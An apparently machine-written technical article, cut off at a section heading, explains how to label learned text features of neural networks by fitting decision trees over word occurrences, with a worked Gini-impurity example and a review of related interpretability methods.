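# Labelling learned text features with decision trees over word occurrences

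## Learned text features and why they need labels

A neural network trained on text learns thousands of features, which are internal numbers that are high for some texts and low or zero for others. These features have no names, so anyone who wants to know what one tracks has to work it out from the texts on which it is active. One way is to fit a small decision tree that uses the words in a text to predict whether the feature is active. The words the tree uses then serve as the feature's label. These labels work best for features whose activity depends mainly on vocabulary.

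### Tokens, vectors and activations

Before a network can process text such as the invented headline "Boston win after Reyes scores 31 points", a program splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Here we treat each of the seven words as one token. At every layer, the network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a classifier that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech and uses vectors of 768 numbers. A token's vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so "points" has a different vector in the headline than in "the minister made three points".

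A feature is a single number computed from such a vector, and its value on a token is its activation. The feature is active when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature that is active on tokens related to sports statistics. In the headline, it might be active on "31" and "points" and zero on "after".

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a characteristic that a text may or may not have. They call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A label is therefore a claim that a particular feature corresponds to a particular concept, and the claim can be wrong.

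### Why single neurons are hard to name

Many of a network's neurons are hard to label because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because any one text involves only a few of the features.

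Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive situations, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron is active only on A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because that gives the lower loss.

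Some neurons are still readable. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes "unigram" neurons, which are active almost exactly when the current token is one particular word or part of a word, so they are very easy to describe with a word list. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Neurons therefore match the learned features that were supposed to improve on them in how few units a behaviour needs, but this does not establish that each of those neurons has a short description. A tree can be fitted to either neurons or learned features, since it needs only a column of activations.

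### Sparse autoencoders

Most current work on naming features nevertheless starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the vectors of the first as combinations of a few features out of a large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a standard form. The encoder computes the activation of feature *i* from a token's vector **x**:

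$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions **d**ᵢ, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant vector **b**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over many tokens:

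$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\right]$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, and a larger λ pushes more activations to zero. Some designs drop the activity penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations. Kerrigan and colleagues used *k* = 8, so each token of a news article has 8 active features out of 6,144.

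Autoencoders can be far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Methods that learn labels from examples cannot label such features, because they have no active texts to learn from.

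Researchers disagree about how real these features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while still reconstructing the data well. On real language models, autoencoders with key parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A label that predicts a feature's activations therefore shows a pattern in when the feature is active, but does not show whether the language model uses it.

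*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), points out that information may be present even when a feature for it is inactive. An autoencoder may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may absorb part of a broader one. For example, a general "sport" feature could be zero on tennis reports because a separate tennis feature covers them. A decision tree fitted to the sport feature might then use the word "tennis" to predict that the feature is inactive.

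### From one value per token to one value per text

A decision tree over word occurrences splits whole texts by whether they contain a given word, such as "points", so it needs one value of the feature per text. There are two ways to get this value.

The direct way to get features of whole texts is to compute them on an embedding, a single vector that represents an entire text. O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) did this in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* for the abstracts of about 425,000 papers in astronomy and computer science. Each abstract has one vector, so each feature has one activation per abstract. The features they found range from narrow scientific topics to humorous writing.

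The alternative is to compute features on every token and pool the results. If a text has *T* tokens and the feature's activation on token *t* is *a*ₜ, the common choices are:

$$a_{\max} = \max_t a_t, \qquad a_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_t, \qquad a_{\text{any}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a_t > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where θ is the threshold for activity. Suppose the sports-statistics feature has activations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.4, 3.5 and 2.1 on the seven tokens of the headline. The maximum is 3.5, the mean is 1.0, and with θ = 0 the text counts as active. Now let the headline open a 700-token article that contains no other statistics, and suppose the opening activations stay the same. The maximum is still 3.5 and the text still counts as active, but the mean has dropped to 0.01.

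In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a feature's maximum over the tokens in a text and convert it to yes or no. Kerrigan and colleagues count a feature as active on a text if it is active on any token, and use the maximum where they need a number. It isn't settled which method is best. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues report in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary note on detecting harmful prompts, that the maximum did better than the last token's value on every synthetic dataset but worse on the dataset they call "human". They suspect overfitting, since taking the maximum leaves about a hundred times more active features per prompt.

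This choice determines what a word in the list can mean. With the maximum or the any-token rule, one token can make a text active, so a listed word may be the token on which the feature was active. With the mean, the listed words will tend to come from texts that dwell on a subject. A whole-text embedding has no activations for individual tokens, so a listed word can only be a sign of what the text as a whole is like.

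Even in the favourable case, the presence of a word can correlate with the presence of an active token simply because longer texts are more likely to contain each. The token may also be active because of another word in the text. Kerrigan and colleagues note that when a user copies a snippet out of an article and tests it separately, the activations may not match, because tokens outside the snippet had influenced them.

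### What labels are for

Nobody can read the examples for every feature. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, and they could work with it only because 61,521 descriptions already existed. Labels support several tasks besides inspection.

Auditing a classifier is the clearest example of why features need labels. Kerrigan and colleagues rank features by how they relate to errors, for instance by the share of a feature's active articles that the model assigned to Business when they belonged to Sci/Tech. The ranking identifies a feature, but people need a label to tell what sort of article the model gets wrong. Three of the five doctoral students who tried the tool wanted to search for features by the tokens they tend to be active on, which a word list would let them do directly.

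Comparing datasets works in much the same way. Jiang and colleagues count how often each feature is active in two collections of texts, subtract, and read the labels of the features with the largest gaps. They found, for example, that the model Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models. They also look for surprising pairs of features that occur together, and discard a pair if its two labels are similar in meaning. Because this calculation uses the labels, a bad one can hide a finding or produce a false one. In search, O'Neill and colleagues let users shift a query's meaning by raising or lowering chosen features, which helps little if users don't know what the features stand for.

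Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. When the concept is already known, simpler tools often do better. In their review of 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on autoencoder features did not outperform classifiers built on the language model's own vectors. The autoencoder identifies the concepts it discovers only by index number.

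Most of these labels are phrases that a language model writes after processing some texts that activate the feature. A label of any form is a hypothesis about when the feature is active, as Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, and a few selected active examples are weak evidence for it. Correct predictions on unseen texts, both active and inactive, are better evidence, and a decision tree produces such predictions directly.

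### Decision trees and the imitation of networks

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. The first question is at the root, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The depth is the largest number of questions on any path from root to leaf. A tree of yes-or-no questions with depth *d* has at most 2ᵈ − 1 questions and 2ᵈ leaves, so a tree of depth four has at most 15 questions. Here, the fitting program chooses each question by how well it separates texts on which the feature is active from texts on which it is not.

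Decision trees over words are already used in spam filtering. *An Efficient Classification Model for Cyber Text* (2025) fits them to spam and phishing messages and treats the words nearest the root as the strongest influences on the classification. For the sports-statistics feature, a tree might split first on "points" and predict that the feature is inactive when the word is missing. When the word is present, a second split on "inflation" could separate match reports from financial news.

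Using a tree to describe a neural network is a thirty-year-old idea. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree to reproduce a network's answers, whether or not they are correct. TREPAN uses the network to label the training examples, and where too few of them reach a branch, it generates artificial examples for the network to label. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing the question at each node. It always extends the tree at the node where doing so could most improve agreement with the network, measured as the share of examples that reach the node multiplied by the share of those that the tree still classifies differently from the network. A question may also combine conditions, as in "at least two of these three hold".

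Craven and Shavlik judged the trees by fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree. With at most 15 questions per tree, fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA promoter task to 95.9% on Congressional voting records. On heart-disease data, the network's accuracy was 84.5% and the TREPAN tree's was 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the data. Fidelity is the measure that matters for labelling, because a label should match what the feature does, even where the feature behaves oddly.

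TREPAN generates artificial examples by drawing each attribute separately. Drawing words this way would produce random jumbles on which a feature's activation may mean little, so a tree over words has to rely mainly on real texts.

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024) also raise an objection to the whole approach in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, arguing that traditional tree algorithms cannot produce trees both small and accurate enough to mimic a network, except in very small problems. This is a fair criticism of trees meant to replace an entire network. A tree that labels a single feature has much less to mimic, though some features will still be too complicated for a small tree.

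### Trees over features and trees over words

Decision trees appear in this literature in two opposite roles. In one, a tree over features, the tree tests a network's internal features and its leaves give a class. Hada and colleagues trained one on the internal features of an image classifier. Its error on test images was 7.90%, against 6.79% for the network, and it used 1,366 of the 8,192 available features. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did something similar with text. Their simplified example is a tree of depth two whose three questions test whether particular features are active, and whose leaves classify a prompt as harmful or harmless. The tree is easy to read only because they already knew what the three features meant, for example that one is active on mentions of dangerous pathogens, so this kind of tree needs features that are already labelled.

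Decision trees over word occurrences produce labels for learned text features. Each tree tests which words occur in a text to predict whether one feature is active, and this yields a word list. The most similar published trees come from work on networks trained on games and logic, not on ordinary language.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They fitted decision trees of depth four, each predicting a single neuron's activation from facts about the board, such as whether a given square is empty. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation, and trees did better than both a sparse linear model and a classic rule learner. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the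 neurons the trees described with the trees' outputs. Its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons, which suggests that the trees had captured something the network depends on.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reports that trees with only four leaves predicted well whether neurons in a network for logical formulas were highly active, and that larger trees did not predict significantly better. Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis on a smaller version of Othello, fitted trees to learned sparse features instead of neurons. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features had a tree with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that are real with the share of real activations that the tree predicts.

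The same procedure gives a word list when it uses word occurrences instead of board facts. The evidence from games only partly applies to text, because a list of which words occur leaves out their order and most of their context, while a list that marks each square as empty, the player's own or the opponent's describes an Othello position completely.

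## How a tree over word occurrences produces a word list

Decision trees over words are already used in text classification. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, a survey of the field, describes classifiers whose nodes test for individual terms, most of them recorded as present or absent. Those trees predict a document's category, while a tree used for labelling predicts a feature's activation.

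### The procedure

1. Collect several thousand texts of the kind the network normally processes, and set some aside for testing. Rare features need more texts: if a feature is active on one text in a thousand, 5,000 texts will contain only about five active ones. Singh and colleagues trained trees on between 60 and 30,000 Othello games and found little improvement beyond about 6,000.

2. Run the network on each text and record the feature's activation. If the feature has a value for every token, reduce these to one value per text, for example by taking the maximum.

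3. Build the presence table, with a row for each text and a column for each token. Enter 1 if the token occurs anywhere in the text and 0 if it doesn't.

4. Choose the target, which is what the tree will predict. It can be yes or no, depending on whether the activation exceeds a threshold, or it can be the activation itself.

5. Grow the tree. The fitting program tries every token at the root and keeps the one that best separates the texts by the target. It repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups, and stops at a depth limit or when no token helps enough.

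6. Read off the tokens in the tree's questions and give each one a sign. Among the texts that reach a question, compare those that contain the token with those that don't. The token is a positive word if the feature is active more often (or has a higher mean activation) when the token is present, and a negative word if the opposite holds.

Four invented headlines show what the program works from. The feature here is one that tends to be active on football news.

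| Text | goal | league | career | Feature active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late goal sends Leeds top of the league | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| How to set yourself a career goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| League officials delay the cup draw | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Rain expected across the north | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

A real table has thousands of columns, nearly all of them zero in any given row. The program has no information about what the words mean. With these four headlines, it would choose "league" first only because that column has a 1 in exactly the rows where the feature is active.

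### How the program chooses a word

For a yes-or-no target, the usual measure of how mixed a group of texts is is Gini impurity. If a share *p* of the texts in the group activate the feature, the impurity is:

$$G(p) = 2p(1-p)$$

This is the probability that two texts picked at random from the group, with replacement, differ in whether they activate the feature. It is 0 when all or none of the texts activate the feature and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them do.

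A useful question splits a mixed group into two purer ones. Suppose *n* of the *N* texts reach a question, *n*₁ of them contain the token and *n*₀ do not, and the active shares in those two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₀. The weighted decrease in impurity is:

$$\Delta = \frac{n}{N}\left[G(p) - \frac{n_1}{n}G(p_1) - \frac{n_0}{n}G(p_0)\right]$$

The program computes this for every token and picks the largest. A little algebra gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

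$$\Delta = \frac{2\,n_1 n_0}{nN}\,(p_1 - p_0)^2$$

The squared term is large when the token makes a big difference to whether the feature is active. The fraction in front is large when many texts reach the question and the token splits them evenly. The choice of words for the list is therefore a compromise between how reliably a word indicates the feature and how many texts contain it.

### A worked example

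Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts activate the football feature. Before any split, *p* is 0.1 and the impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

"Goal" occurs in 60 texts, of which 54 are active, so that group has an active share of 0.9 and an impurity of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Of the other 940 texts, 46 are active, which gives an active share of 0.0489 and an impurity of 0.0931. The weighted average impurity is 0.06 × 0.18 + 0.94 × 0.0931 = 0.0983. The impurity before the split was also 0.18, so the decrease is 0.18 − 0.0983 = 0.0817. We assume that no other token gives a larger decrease, so "goal" goes at the root.

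The program now treats the two groups separately. Among the 940 texts without "goal", "league" occurs in 40, of which 32 are active. Only 14 of the remaining 900 are active. The 940 texts contributed 0.94 × 0.0931 = 0.0875 to the overall impurity before the split and contribute 0.04 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.0306 = 0.0404 after it, a decrease of 0.0471.

Of the 60 texts with "goal", 5 contain "career", and none of those is active. Of the other 55, 54 are active. Splitting on "career" reduces the contribution from 0.06 × 0.18 = 0.0108 to 0.055 × 0.0357 = 0.0020, a decrease of 0.0088.

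| Token | Texts reaching the question (active) | With the token (active) | Without it (active) | Decrease in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 1,000 (100) | 60 (54) | 940 (46) | 0.0817 |
| league | 940 (46) | 40 (32) | 900 (14) | 0.0471 |
| career | 60 (54) | 5 (0) | 55 (54) | 0.0088 |

The finished tree has two levels of questions and four leaves. Each leaf predicts whatever is true of most of its texts:

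```
Does "goal" occur?
├─ yes: does "career" occur?
│       ├─ yes: inactive   (0 of 5 texts active)
│       └─ no:  active     (54 of 55 texts active)
└─ no:  does "league" occur?
        ├─ yes: active     (32 of 40 texts active)
        └─ no:  inactive   (14 of 900 texts active)
```

The word list is *goal, league, not career*. "Goal" and "league" are positive words because the feature is active more often when they are present, and "career" is a negative word.

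The tree predicts that the feature is active on 55 + 40 = 95 texts and is right about 86 of them, so its precision is 86/95, or 90.5%. It finds 86 of the 100 active texts, so its recall is 86%. It makes 23 errors, 9 on inactive texts and 14 on active ones, for an accuracy of 97.7%. Accuracy makes any label for a rare feature look good, since always predicting "inactive" would already score 90% here. All these scores come from the texts used to grow the tree, so fidelity has to be measured on the texts set aside at the start.

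### What the list leaves out

The tree is equivalent to the logical rule that the feature is active if "goal" occurs without "career", or if "league" occurs without "goal". Singh and colleagues present their Othello trees in this form, joining the conditions along each path with "and" and the paths that end in active leaves with "or".

The word list drops this structure, which can mislead readers. For example, if a text about a footballer's career contains "league" and "career" but not "goal", the tree predicts that the feature is active, because it tests for "career" only when "goal" is present. Someone reading the list could reasonably guess that the feature is inactive. A token can also appear on two branches with different signs, in which case the list should show both uses.

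The counts also apply only within a branch. The 40 texts with "league" are the ones that don't contain "goal". Many of the texts with "goal" may also contain "league", but the tree doesn't test for it there, so the sign of "league" summarises only part of its relationship to the feature.

Sorting the words by their contribution gives some idea of their relative importance. The three questions together reduce impurity by 0.1377, of which "goal" accounts for 59%, "league" for 34% and "career" for 6%. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) uses such a ranking in a tool for comparing code written by different language models. The tool fits a tree that tells two sets of code apart and lists the 15 tokens that contribute most. A user can also exclude a token and retrain the tree to see whether other tokens can replace it. The same check would work for a feature. If removing "goal" produced an equally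 good tree with "match" at its root, the original list would have included only one of several interchangeable words.

### Predicting the activation itself

When the target is the raw activation, the program replaces impurity with variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. For *n* texts with activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and mean *ā*, the variance is:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar{a})^2$$

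The best token is the one that reduces the weighted variance most. This reduction has almost the same form as before, with mean activations in place of active shares:

$$\Delta_V = \frac{n_1 n_0}{nN}\,(\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0)^2$$

If we code active as 1 and inactive as 0, the variance of a group is *p*(1 − *p*), half its Gini impurity, so the two measures always choose the same token. They give different trees only when the sizes of the activations add information.

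That information can be useful. A feature might activate weakly on a passing mention of football and strongly on a match report, and a tree fitted to the raw activations could separate the two. Each leaf holds a mean activation, so the tree predicts how strongly the feature will activate as well as whether it will.

The drawback is that a few very high activations can dominate the tree. Suppose that in the example above, 95 of the active texts have an activation of 2 and the other five have an activation of 20. Only those five contain "penalty", and none of them contains "goal". With a yes-or-no target, "penalty" reduces impurity by only 0.0081, a tenth as much as "goal". With the raw activation as the target, "penalty" reduces variance by 1.95, compared with 0.15 for "goal", so the tree splits on "penalty" first. Both trees are valid, but the yes-or-no tree finds words that mark most of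 the active texts, while the raw-value tree finds words that mark the texts with the highest activations.

A yes-or-no target is usually better for a word list, because most features are inactive on most texts and the label is meant to describe when they become active. Raw values suit features that are active to some degree on almost every text.

A yes-or-no target needs a threshold. Singh and colleagues, who fitted both kinds of tree, counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a tenth of its maximum in the training data. This excludes faint activations but makes the threshold depend on a single extreme example. For their raw-value trees, they had to decide afterwards which leaves counted as active. They used Otsu's method, which chooses the cut-off that minimizes the variance within the two groups. Anyone who wants a signed rule from a raw-value tree has to make a similar choice.

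### Presence, counts and position

A presence table has the same entry for a text that mentions "goal" once and one that mentions it ten times. This keeps the label simple, because every question has the form "does this token occur?" If the table held counts, a question could be "does this token occur at least three times?", and the list would need a number beside each word. Counts also rise with the length of the text, so a program could pick a common word mainly because it indicates a long text. Dividing each count by the number of words in the text reduces this problem but makes the questions harder to interpret.

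Some features depend on word counts. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 small and found a few that become active only when one word appears more often than another, or when a word's count passes a certain value. A presence table can't represent either condition. Since the paper reports only a few examples, presence is a reasonable default, and counts are worth trying when a tree over presence fits badly.

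Word order is a more common problem. Many of the rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted require one token to come somewhere before another, such as "If" followed later by "then". A tree can test for both words but not for their order, so a text with "then" in its first sentence and "if" in its last would pass the same tests.

Splitting each text into parts recovers a little of this information. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) recorded separately whether a word occurred in the first or second sentence of a sentence pair. A table for news articles could have one column for "goal" in the headline and another for "goal" in the body. Splitting texts in two doubles the number of columns and leaves fewer 1s in each.

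A tree can more easily handle rules that depend on a word being absent. Friedman and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the first-layer features they studied had a rule in which another token suppresses the activation. They point out that these rules are hard to find by inspecting texts on which a feature is active, because the suppressing token is mostly missing from them. A tree can find these rules because it also learns from texts on which the feature is inactive. In the worked example, "career" is in the list only because of five such texts.

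### Words or subword tokens

The columns of the table can be whole words or the network's own tokens, which include parts of words and match the network's input exactly. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens could activate 76% of the features at one layer of GPT-2 small, so individual tokens are a sensible place to look for an explanation. A single token may not explain everything such a feature does, though, since the feature may also be active on longer phrases.

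Subword tokens can make poor labels, though. If the tokeniser splits "goalkeeper" into "goal" and "keeper", a 1 in the "goal" column may come from either "goal" or "goalkeeper". A fragment such as "ke" could be a good predictor but meaningless to the reader. Many tokenisers also treat "goal", "Goal" and "goal" with a space before it as three different tokens, which divides the evidence for one word among three columns. Each token may then be too rare to be chosen for a split, even if the word as a whole would be.

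Whole words in lower case avoid these problems and are usually the better choice when people will read the list. "Goal" and "goals" still get separate columns unless we merge them, but a feature may be active on only one form, and merging would hide this. For example, it would remove the best evidence for a feature that tracks plurals. A practical compromise is to fit the tree on whole words first and switch to the network's tokens if the fit is poor.

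### Balancing active and inactive texts

Most features are active on only a small fraction of texts, so a random sample contains few active texts. We can instead sample active and inactive texts in equal numbers. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 text openings with the highest activations and 100 random ones with zero activation. We can also keep all the texts and give each active one more weight in the impurity calculation. In the worked example, an active text would count nine times as much as an inactive one.

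Either form of balancing can change which words the tree selects. Suppose that "team" occurs in 150 of the 1,000 texts, 70 of them active. In the original sample, it reduces impurity by 0.047, compared with 0.082 for "goal". With the two classes weighted equally, it reduces impurity by 0.195, compared with 0.179 for "goal", so "team" would now be at the root. Weighting makes the 80 inactive texts that contain "team" count for much less and the extra active texts it covers count for more. Balancing therefore tends to lead to broader words, which find more of the active texts but are less specific to the feature.

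Discarding inactive texts can also remove the examples the tree needs to learn negative words. If we keep only 100 of the 900 inactive texts, there is about a 55% chance that we discard all five that contain both "goal" and "career". The tree then cannot learn that "career" is a negative word. Weighting avoids this problem because it keeps every inactive text.

Balanced data also make a label look more precise than it is. The example tree wrongly predicts activity on 9 of 900 inactive texts, or 1%. In a balanced test with 100 texts of each kind, we would expect 86 correct predictions of activity and one wrong one, for a precision of about 99% instead of 90.5%. The gap grows as features get rarer. If the feature were active on one text in a thousand, a tree with the same recall and error rate on inactive texts would have a precision of only about 8% in ordinary use. The texts for fitting can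 be balanced if necessary, but the test texts should keep the natural proportions of active and inactive texts.

### The closest published methods

No published work appears to label learned text features with a decision tree over word occurrences. Goodfire's *decision trees*, a guide from the interpretability company, builds a tree over features instead of word occurrences, to classify financial news as positive or negative.

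Fitting trees to a network's internal units is an old idea. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a literature review, describes CRED, which approximates hidden and output units with decision trees, and its successor DeepRED, which extends the method to networks with several layers. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes the multi-layer version as too computationally complex for tasks with many inputs, such as image classification. A presence table also has many inputs, but labelling a feature takes only one tree, directly from the words to the feature, rather than a chain of trees through every layer.

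The most similar method is in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026). Each decision tree takes about 700 yes-or-no facts about an Othello game and predicts whether a learned sparse feature is active. Most of the facts describe the board, but some describe which moves have occurred so far. Each move is a token in the network's input, so "has position 8 occurred in the sequence?" is a question about token occurrence. For one sparse-autoencoder feature in the first layer, a tree with only that question had a perfect F1 score. The feature was active only while position 8 had not occurred, so its label as a word list would be *not 8*. A feature in the next layer needed a tree with two questions, and its label would be *not 16, not 17*.

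These features also affect what the network predicts. In one game, Zhang set a feature labelled *not 19* to zero at a single step, and the probability the network gave to move 19 fell from 40.5% to 21.4%. This fits the rules, since a player can't use a square twice. This evidence comes from one game, though, and Zhang presents the interventions as case studies.

The scores fall sharply in later layers. Among sparse-autoencoder features, 35.8% had an F1 above 0.99 in the first layer and 6.8% in the sixth. Some of these scores are probably too high, because Zhang fitted trees to features with as few as three active examples and chose each tree's depth using the same validation scores that the thesis reports. To see why other trees failed, Zhang compared them with random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. A forest succeeded where a single tree failed for only 7.7% of the autoencoder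 features, while both failed for 20.0%. This suggests that the main limitation was the list of facts available to the trees. If the same holds for text, changing the table's columns may help more than fitting a more complicated model.

The most similar work on ordinary language is by Mu and Andreas, who studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They examined neurons near the network's output, using 10,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, they recorded which of the 2,000 most common words occurred, along with parts of speech and the overlap between the two sentences. They counted a neuron as active when its activation was above zero, and left out neurons active on fewer than 500 pairs.

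They built formulas from "and", "or" and "not" one piece at a time, rather than growing trees, and kept the ten best candidates at each step. They scored each formula by intersection over union, which is the number of examples where the formula holds and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. A tree's paths are also combinations of "and", "or" and "not", so both methods can produce the same labels. However, the first word in a tree is never changed once it is chosen, while the formula search keeps several alternatives as it proceeds.

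One of the resulting formulas, which scored 0.239, holds when the second sentence contains "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" and the first does not contain "sits". Another, which mostly detects that "man" is in the first sentence but not the second, scored 0.123. The tree in the worked example would score 86/109, or 0.79, so real neurons can be much harder to describe with a few words than the football feature. Mu and Andreas found that scores kept improving even beyond 30 terms, but formulas that long are not much use as labels.

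### XNNTab

XNNTab is the closest related method that names sparse-autoencoder features by learning rules from examples. It works on tabular data, such as census records, instead of text. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert introduced it in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025) and extended the tests from two datasets to seven in *XNNTAB* (2025). The system trains a network to classify the rows of a table, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's last hidden layer. Its final prediction is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, so a person who knows what each feature means can follow how it was made.

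The labels come from Skope-rules, a program that fits many decision trees and keeps their best paths as separate rules. For each feature, Elhadri and colleagues mark the rows with the highest activations as positive and all others as negative, and Skope-rules searches for conditions that pick out the positive rows. The researchers set the required precision to 1.0, so a rule should match no negative rows, and the minimum recall to 0.2. They keep the qualifying rule that covers the most positive rows. They tried five activation cut-offs on each dataset and used the one that produced rules for the most features.

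One of the datasets, Spambase, comes close to a word table. Its columns give the frequency of certain words and characters in each email and the length of the longest run of capital letters. The rules for three of its features are below, with thresholds rounded and frequencies in percent.

| Rule found by Elhadri and colleagues | Strongly activating emails | Share covered by the rule |
|---|---|---|
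| "edu" at most 0.125, "!" above 0.065, run of capitals longer than 9 | 2,340 | 42% |
| "hp" above 0.375, "receive" at most 0.225, "!" at most 0.066 | 1,415 | 33% |
| "!" above 0.078, "$" above 0.060, run of capitals longer than 42 | 833 | 40% |

These are recognisably word lists with signs. The last row describes emails with exclamation marks, dollar signs and long stretches of capitals, which is a fair description of spam. The rules are also short, averaging 2.4 conditions across the seven datasets.

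The rules' coverage is less impressive. On Spambase, four of the five rules miss more than half of the emails that strongly activate the corresponding feature, and Elhadri and colleagues calculated coverage on the training data. Their description of the system as fully interpretable therefore seems too strong. XNNTab predicts well on Spambase, with an average F1 across the two classes of 0.948, compared with 0.915 for an ordinary decision tree. But it bases those predictions on the features' actual activations, and the rules account for only some of those activations.

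Coverage varies a lot between features. In the first version, Elhadri and colleagues used only the numerical columns of a census dataset, and the rule "capital gain above 22,587.5" covered all 210 rows that strongly activated one feature. Another feature got nearly the same rule with one extra condition, and it also covered 210 rows. Two features with almost identical labels may be duplicates, or they may differ in ways that the available columns don't capture. Elhadri and colleagues list removing redundant rules as future work.

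The main difference from the tree in the worked example is the demand for perfect precision. That demand would rule out the football tree's best path, "goal" without "career", which is right on 54 of 55 texts, and the path through "league", which is right on 32 of 40. The tree keeps both paths and covers 86% of the active texts, with nine false alarms.

The requirement is also a weaker safeguard with words than with census data. The XNNTab datasets have fewer than 60 columns, while a presence table has thousands, so many more combinations of words will match only active texts by chance. The minimum recall gives some protection, because in the football example a rule would have to cover at least 20 of the 100 active texts. But if a feature has only ten active texts, a rule would have to cover only two, which can easily happen by chance.

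## Choosing how far to prune the tree and the vocabulary

Every extra question in the tree adds a word to the label, and readers will take that word as part of what the feature means. A word that corrects the prediction on three texts in a thousand looks just as important in the list as one that accounts for half of the active texts. When people use a tree only for prediction, an extra question does little harm as long as accuracy on new texts doesn't fall.

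The tree that predicts best can therefore be far too large to use as a label. In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) fitted trees to separate tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis, using word scores from patients' symptom descriptions. They had 1,994 texts for training and 997 for testing.

| Depth | Most words the tree could use | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
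| 5 | 31 | 84.9% | 81.6% |
| 7 | 127 | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 94.1% | 83.5% |

Past depth seven, the tree was overfitting the training texts. Going from depth three to depth seven is clearly worthwhile for diagnosis, but it takes up to 120 more words to gain 5.5 points of accuracy.

### Limits on growth

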